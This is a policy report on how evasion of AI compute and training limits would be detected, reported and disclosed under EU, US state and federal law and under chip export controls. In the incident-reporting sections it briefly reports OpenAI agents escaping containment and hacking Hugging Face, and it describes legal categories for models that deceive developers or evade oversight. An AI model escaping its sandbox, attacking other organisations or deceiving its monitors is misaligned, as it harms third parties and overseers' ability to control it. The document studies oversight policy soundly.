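# Reporting and disclosing evasion of AI compute and training agreements

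## What counts as evading a limit on AI compute or training?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Regulators are interested in compute because it depends on physical chips, which use a lot of electricity and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the supply chain for these chips as narrow and open to monitoring. Some governments already restrict who may buy the chips, or place duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. Researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed going further by limiting the training itself or how fast a company may move from one model to the next.

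People can deliberately get around any of these limits, which is called evasion. Whoever discovers it has to decide whom to tell, how quickly, and whether the public should know. Reporting means telling a designated authority, a partner or an inspectorate (an international body with its own inspectors), usually in confidence. Disclosure means making the evasion known more widely. The two can conflict, since early disclosure may expose an informant, while keeping a report confidential may leave other parties to the agreement unaware of the evasion.

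### The size of a training run

In a training run, a developer's chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. The size of the whole run is the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 has one at 10^26.

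A rough estimate of a run's size takes four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the speed the chips actually reach, divided by the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* defines it. OpenAI's GPT-4 makes a convenient example. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Take 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, and the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion operations a second. Assume a utilisation of 35%. Then:

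25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold but less than a quarter of the Californian one. The same chips would need about 14 months to reach 10^26. A newer Nvidia chip, the H100, is about three times as fast, so 100,000 of them at the same utilisation would reach 10^26 in about five weeks.

An outsider seldom knows all four numbers, and one who can only estimate the chips and the dates will end up with a wide range. If the true utilisation was 40%, for example, the answer rises to 2.6 × 10^25. Inspectors can also work backwards from a forbidden run to the chip-hours it would need. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, outsiders check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. On the assumptions above, GPT-4 took about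 57 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take about 250 million. A gap of two or three million hours in one site's registry would need an explanation, but on its own it could not support an accusation of crossing 10^26.

### Which limits exist in December 2026

In this report, a compute or training agreement means any law, treaty, contract or pledge that limits AI chips, training runs or their pace, or that requires parties to declare them. Some are binding, some are voluntary, and many are only proposals.

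There are two kinds of binding rules. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Other laws, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois, place duties on the developers of the largest models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the state laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws sets a ceiling on training, so a developer who crosses the threshold takes on obligations but may continue training.

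Voluntary pledges go further on paper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei recounts that the company, which develops the Claude models, has committed itself to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Under a White House accord, AI companies also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company kept its pledge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism of Anthropic, pointing out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for the training run or will see the new one. The criticism is fair, but the same article notes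 that Anthropic had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A voluntary promise can gain some legal force this way, though the duty is then to tell investors the truth, and the company remains free to change its plans.

Other measures have only been proposed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, as the most representative form of pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of capability growth. Amodei has outlined a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In California, a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened has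 recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

No publicly known binding agreement between states or between companies yet caps training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still proposing that companies individually adopt common limits, and Amodei was still sketching what a law might contain. Evasion today therefore means getting chips past export controls or dodging a duty to declare or report. Evasion of a training cap remains hypothetical, and writing on how to handle it relies on analogy and design work.

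### Four ways to break the rules

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on detecting two violations of an international agreement, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. These categories help an inspector decide where to look. Someone deciding whom to tell, and how serious an accusation to make, also needs to know what the suspected party declared and whether it acted on purpose.

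| What went wrong | Over a limit? | What the authority has heard | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental excess | Yes | Often nothing, until someone notices | No |
| Late or missing declaration | Not necessarily | Nothing, or nothing in time | Only if the silence was deliberate |
| False declaration | Often | Something untrue | Yes, if the party knew it was untrue |
| Concealed run or data centre | Usually | Nothing | Yes |

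A developer who accidentally exceeds a limit has breached it but not evaded it, and this can easily happen near the threshold. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer plans a run of fixed duration that will use 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP at an expected utilisation of 35%. If utilisation reaches 38% and the developer uses the extra speed to train on more data, the run ends at 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. Unclear counting rules can also cause confusion. Scher and Thiergart base their threshold on pretraining, and note that an agreement might later have to cover post-training or inference (running the finished model). If the agreement doesn't specify which of these count, two honest engineers could disagree about whether a model exceeds the limit.

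A missing declaration is harder to interpret, because a company whose lawyers misunderstood the rule looks the same from outside, at least at first, as one that hoped nobody would ask. A false declaration gives investigators more to work with, because they can compare it with the evidence. With a concealed run or data centre, there is no declaration to check, and whoever finds signs of it has to establish that it exists. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than hope to detect secret data centres.

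An accidental breach can also become evasion later. A developer who discovers that it accidentally exceeded a limit and reports the excess has committed a breach. If it discovers the excess and then files figures that omit it, it has made a false declaration, and the evasion begins with that decision. An accuser who knows only that a training run was too large does not yet know which of these happened.

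### From detection to public disclosure

Several steps separate the first sign of a violation from a public statement, and different people may take each one. Wasil and colleagues cover the first step in detail, describing ten methods of detection. A state can use some of these without the other side's permission, drawing on satellite images, power consumption, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. The paper calls these methods national technical means, though in arms control the term usually refers to instruments such as satellites. Other methods require access, chiefly inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The rest rely on the chips themselves, which could report their location or use. The first person to notice something might therefore be an image analyst, a customs officer, a bank employee, an engineer or an inspector. No single method is foolproof,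 and some are not yet usable. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed still needed years of research. Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the US government to speed up that work in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written after the pacing debate began.

Attribution follows detection and means working out what happened, who did it and on whose orders. An infrared image can show that a building gives off a lot of heat, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, or whether a government knew. Even a visit may not settle this. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors of a data centre would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised run there. Intelligence agencies and inspectorates would do most of this work in a dispute between states,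 while a regulator, embedded evaluators or the company's own investigators would do it in a dispute about a company.

The confidential report may come before attribution is complete, and often should, because an engineer who sees one suspicious job on a cluster can't finish the inquiry alone. Reports can come from employees, evaluators, chip sellers, the offending company or foreign governments. Depending on the agreement, they go to a national regulator, a partner government or an inspectorate, though many pledges name no recipient. Reporting duties also have thresholds, and an alarming event can fall below them. When AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California took the view that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

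A formal finding of non-compliance is a decision by a competent body or state that a party has broken its obligations. Under domestic law, a regulator or court makes this decision. Under a treaty, the governing board of an inspectorate may make it, as at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. If a treaty creates no such body, each state reaches its own conclusion, and the accused state is free to reject it.

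Any of these people can make a suspicion public at any stage. An employee can go to a journalist before any authority has heard of the matter. Private analysts can publish what they see in commercial satellite images. Wasil and colleagues mention the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used such images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. In cases like that, governments have to respond to a public suspicion before anyone has made a finding. Wasil and colleagues leave how an institution should handle a suspected violation to future work.

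### What a compute limit misses

A compute threshold makes sense only if the size of a training run indicates how dangerous the model is. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they use it as a proxy, because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. The proxy weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a faster rate of improvement than earlier studies had, though one broadly consistent with theirs. If, for example, the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's.

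Anthropic's own figures suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to an account of the article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. A pseudonymous forum user noted in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that the count includes reinforcement learning, and called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply cautioned that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, which seems right. The figure puts capable models under the line, including some that advanced the frontier when they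 came out, but not necessarily Anthropic's strongest.

A developer who trains a model like that below a threshold hasn't evaded the limit, so there is no violation to report. Observers also can't conclude that a developer exceeded a cap just because its model is impressive. Outsiders had little information for estimating the compute used to train Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes one speculation of about 10^27 FLOP, inferred from the company's overall supply of chips, and found no reliable estimates for recent models. An accusation based on that kind of guess could rest on a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

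Pachocki, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring the model instead of the machines. Perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the idea but notes that the score ignores everything after pretraining and varies with the data and how a developer splits text into units. Kaplan also makes the first objection and gives figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

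Kaplan would therefore combine several checks, including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and auditors inside the company. Together, these would probably catch models that a compute threshold misses, but they would also make violations harder to prove. Chips and days can be counted, at least in principle, whereas a company accused of exceeding a capability limit can dispute which test was used, how it was run and what the score means.

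## Which laws make AI developers report a breach?

The European Union and three American states use compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers must give them information. Most of that information concerns harm, such as a death, the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over a system. Only the EU requires a developer to tell the authorities that a particular model has crossed the threshold. None of the four laws requires a developer to report that it deliberately evaded a duty, or that a rival or customer did.

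### The European two-week notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers have to book chips in advance, so they usually know before training begins that a model will meet the threshold. Once training begins, 100,000 H100 chips running at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier take only a little over three days to pass 10^25 FLOP.

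The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it still has to notify the Commission. If it doesn't and the Commission finds out, the Commission can classify the model as one with systemic risk. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so the public eventually learns that a model crossed the threshold, even if the developer reported this in confidence.

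A separate duty covers serious incidents, which developers of these models must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code of Practice, a detailed guide that companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this phrase into deadlines. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list them for staff at AI companies:

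- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this part of the Code. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

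Under Article 90 of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel could therefore report a model that its developer never declared. Its members have no right to inspect data centres, so they would have to work from public evidence or persuade the Commission to demand documents.

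The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, did not change the August 2026 date. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a different category that includes software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

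The duty to notify is less clear for a model that stays inside the company. Kodama and Chen describe the safety requirements as binding on companies whose models are deployed in the EU, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Yet the two-week notification period can start before the model is even trained. A developer that always meant to keep a model for its own researchers could argue that it never had to notify anyone. Training runs for such models are the kind that would be most important to detect under an agreement on the pace of AI development.

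### Three state laws about incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Developers don't have to tell the state that they have crossed this threshold, but they must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

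The law requires developers to report four kinds of event. Three involve harm: death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

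Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Large developers that break these rules or fail to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and hid an incident would also break the law, but it would not risk this fine.

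California keeps the reports confidential. Their contents are closed to public-records requests and go instead to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must give the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

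New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident and require more detail in their frameworks, but Kodama and Chen consider it otherwise quite similar to California's law. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

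In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. Here too a developer has 72 hours to report, but the period starts when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. This makes it harder for a company to put off the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. The text also settles one of the counting problems described earlier, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both count towards the 10^26 operations.

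Illinois comes a little closer than California to a register of frontier developers. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement, and renew it at least once a year, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Filing shows that the company has crossed the threshold at some point, but the statement omits how many models it has trained, how large they were and where it trained them. A company that files false information faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it leaves the information uncorrected.

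| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
| Trigger | Model passes 10^25 FLOP, or will; serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
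| Deadline | Two weeks for the threshold; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets; list of models is public | Closed to records requests; annual anonymised report | Similar to California | Closed to records requests; annual anonymised report from 2029 |
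| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Must a developer report that a training run crossed the threshold? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Must it report its own evasion? | No, but misleading answers can bring a fine | No, but false safety statements can bring a fine | No | No, but it must correct a false disclosure statement |
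| Must it report a rival's or customer's evasion? | No | No | No | No |

Several of these laws protect employees who report violations, and separate rules cover chip sellers and cloud companies. Neither the protections nor the separate rules change what the developer has to report.

### When a hidden training run would come to light

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue secretly trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and lets only its own researchers use it. None of the state laws would require the developer to report anything during the training, because a run that harms nobody does not count as an incident.

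California requires developers to send quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, which becomes relevant once the researchers start using the model. A developer that had assessed the hidden model would have to include that assessment, while one that had not could say it had nothing to summarise. That excuse would be weaker if the developer's published framework promised to assess every model, since ignoring the framework is itself a violation.

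If something then went wrong, the duty to report would depend on the type of incident and the jurisdiction. If thieves stole the model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the European Code would have five days to report the theft, provided the Act covered the model. California would not require a report. If the model deceived the people monitoring it, and this made a catastrophe materially more likely, California would require a report even without an injury. The state's reporting form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An honest report could therefore reveal a model that state officials did not know about, but a secret run that went smoothly would remain secret.

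The Hugging Face hack shows how serious an incident must be before California law requires a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a state hearing in August 2026 that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the hack caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The first reason rules out most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. The second is more doubtful, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so Snow's conclusion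 may still be right.

The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI made its own announcement some days later. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, and that it wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security. That would catch more incidents like this one, but the size of the training run would still go unreported.

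### Allegations under SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) describes both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging research, and OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

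OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and its tests indicated that this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies, with no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

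The Midas Project made this case by comparing the framework that the law requires OpenAI to publish with the safety report that OpenAI released alongside the model. It needed no leak or inspection. This method works for public promises, but it would not have worked for an undeclared training run, because there would have been no safety report to compare.

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. After the Hugging Face hack, state attorneys general relied on older laws, warning OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened an investigation into the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. These laws might be harder to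 apply to a concealed training run, because it need not involve deceived customers or stolen data.

### The federal rule that lapsed

The United States briefly had a federal rule that went further than Europe's. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national security, to require reports from AI companies. A company had to report if it was training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and had to disclose its security measures and safety test results. Anyone with a computing cluster above a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, had to report its location and computing power.

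Officials could have compared companies' reports on their computing clusters with their reports on training runs. A cluster of that size can reach 10^26 operations in about five weeks, so a company that declared the cluster but no training would have had to explain what the chips were doing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The bills now before Congress do not bring back the requirement to report both clusters and training runs.

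### Bills before Congress

The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement of an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. The bill drops the condition that someone must die or be injured. Any loss of control over a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would count, so the Hugging Face hack would very probably have qualified.

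The bill follows Illinois's approach to compute. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement about itself, but would not have to announce individual training runs. The penalty for having no statement, or for including false information in it, would be $10,000 a day. Other violations of the reporting rules could cost $1 million a day.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, known as independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. This would be a duty to report on another organisation. An assessor that discovered an undeclared run but saw no such risk would not have to make this referral, though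 the finding might appear in its regular report, due at least every six months.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a longer deadline and a much wider scope. Developers would have seven days to report after they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had happened. Reportable events include a model trying to evade oversight, dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, and incidents that only luck prevented. They also include evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. That provision comes closest to the concerns behind pacing agreements, but it covers what a model can do, so a developer could exceed a compute limit without triggering it. The Secretary of Commerce could add other circumstances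 connected with serious harm. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day counts as a separate offence.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk". To block a model, the government would have to convince a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. These grounds do not include exceeding a limit on training.

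None of the three is close to becoming law. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the floor in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By mid-November H.R. 9925 had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government. Moran's bill has one sponsor and is still in its first committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass them before early January, both bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

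If passed, the FRONTIER Act would override the incident-reporting rules in all three state laws in the table above, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. Anthropic's draft would also override some state incident-reporting rules.

### Too many reports, and reports against oneself

A regulator that receives thousands of reports may overlook the few that matter. This risk is greatest for duties to report a model's behaviour. Moran's bill would require developers to report a model that tries to get round a safeguard, which may happen often when a company runs many AI agents. The bill gives the Commerce Department the difficult job of defining the categories clearly and avoiding duplication. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) treats how to sort incident reports as one of California's main decisions in applying SB 53, but also urges the state to make sure it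 receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that California has so far received too little information.

Another House bill would make reporting voluntary. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a programme that the federal standards agency would run to collect reports of AI flaws. That may work for software bugs, which many companies are happy to share, but a company that has deliberately exceeded a training limit has little reason to report it.

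Overload is a much weaker argument against reporting large training runs. Few companies can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that. A regulator that required notice of every run above that size would probably receive a few dozen notices a year, each containing a handful of numbers.

Self-incrimination is a more difficult problem. If a company expects prosecutors to use its report, its lawyers will write it and disclose as little as the law allows. American companies, unlike individuals, cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress could compel them to report. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. A European duty to admit evasion could conflict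 with that rule.

Moran proposes limiting how the government can use a report. Courts could not admit it as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate or punish that company. Officials could still act on it to prevent harm, and prosecutors could still bring a case with evidence they had obtained independently. This seems sensible for accidents, where learning quickly what went wrong matters more than a fine. But it could backfire in cases of deliberate evasion. A developer that had hidden a training run and expected to be caught could file a report first, and prosecutors would then have to prove that each piece of their evidence came from a source other than the report.

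Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to declare the chips, dates and operations for each large run, and to correct any wrong figure by a fixed deadline. The regulator would get the true number without asking the company to describe its own conduct as evasion, and could investigate the motive separately. Illinois has a small version of this in its daily penalty for uncorrected disclosure statements, but the penalty applies to names and addresses, and $1,000 a day is negligible for a frontier developer.

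## What must chip sellers and cloud providers report when export controls are evaded?

US export controls on AI chips have a longer record of discovered evasion than any other limit on compute. Under the current administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. A company that learns of smuggling must stop dealing in the chips involved, but it seldom has to tell anyone about it.

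### What a seller must do once it knows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement rules, *Part 764*, bar anyone from buying, selling, storing, using, moving, financing or servicing a controlled item if they know that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it or is about to. Suppose a distributor sells 500 servers to a data centre in Malaysia and later learns that 50 of them are in Shanghai. The distributor cannot repair those 50 or supply parts for them. It can probably keep servicing the other 450, unless the buyer obtained them by the same deception.

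The distributor can't safely wait for proof. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction.

Telling BIS about the 50 servers is usually optional. Under Part 764, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" the Office of Export Enforcement, and a separate paragraph excludes this notification from the reporting requirements that companies can be punished for ignoring. A distributor that stops servicing the smuggled servers has normally met its legal obligations, even if it doesn't report the violation.

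The main exception is that anyone who has made a statement to BIS, for example in a licence application, must correct it in writing as soon as they receive information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a material fact has changed. If the distributor had told BIS that the Malaysian data centre was the final user, the discovery in Shanghai would probably trigger this duty. This is the closest the regulations come to making a seller report a customer's evasion, but it applies only if the seller has made a statement to BIS. Until November 2026, many sales to Malaysia needed no licence, so there was no licence application to correct.

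### Credit for confessing, and for informing on others

A firm that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in return for a lower penalty, which is called voluntary self-disclosure. For a significant violation, the firm sends a short notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days. For minor violations, it can send a brief report every quarter, and BIS generally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a decision to take no action.

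A company can get the credit only if senior management authorised the disclosure and it arrived before any US agency had learned substantially the same thing from someone else and begun to investigate. BIS decides how much weight to give the disclosure, and it can still refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.

Until 2023, a firm that did not disclose a violation lost only the discount on its penalty. In April of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a memorandum that deliberately not disclosing a significant violation would count against the firm. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) added this policy to the regulations and deleted a note under which failure to disclose was not considered concealment. The same rule gives a firm credit for reporting other companies if the information led to enforcement. But the firm can use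 that credit only when it faces a penalty of its own, so a seller with a clean record gains nothing from it.

Mondaq's *5 Key Takeaways From BIS's Newest Voluntary Self-Disclosure Memorandum* (2024) explains that a firm disclosing a violation also shows that it knows about it, which triggers the ban on dealing in the goods. The firm must then stop and ask BIS for permission to continue. Since September 2024, other people with an interest in the goods have been able to notify BIS and make the same request. This gives innocent buyers a reason to report. For example, a data-centre operator that discovers its servers were diverted cannot lawfully run them without BIS's permission.

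These incentives remained in place after the change of administration. On its page *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, BIS still encourages companies to report their own violations, and in November 2026 it urged a new group of companies to do so.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for several years they appeared free to rent them from cloud providers in other countries. A new BIS rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. Those companies are the ones with their headquarters, or a parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

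The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations and 12 years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers clusters much too small to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

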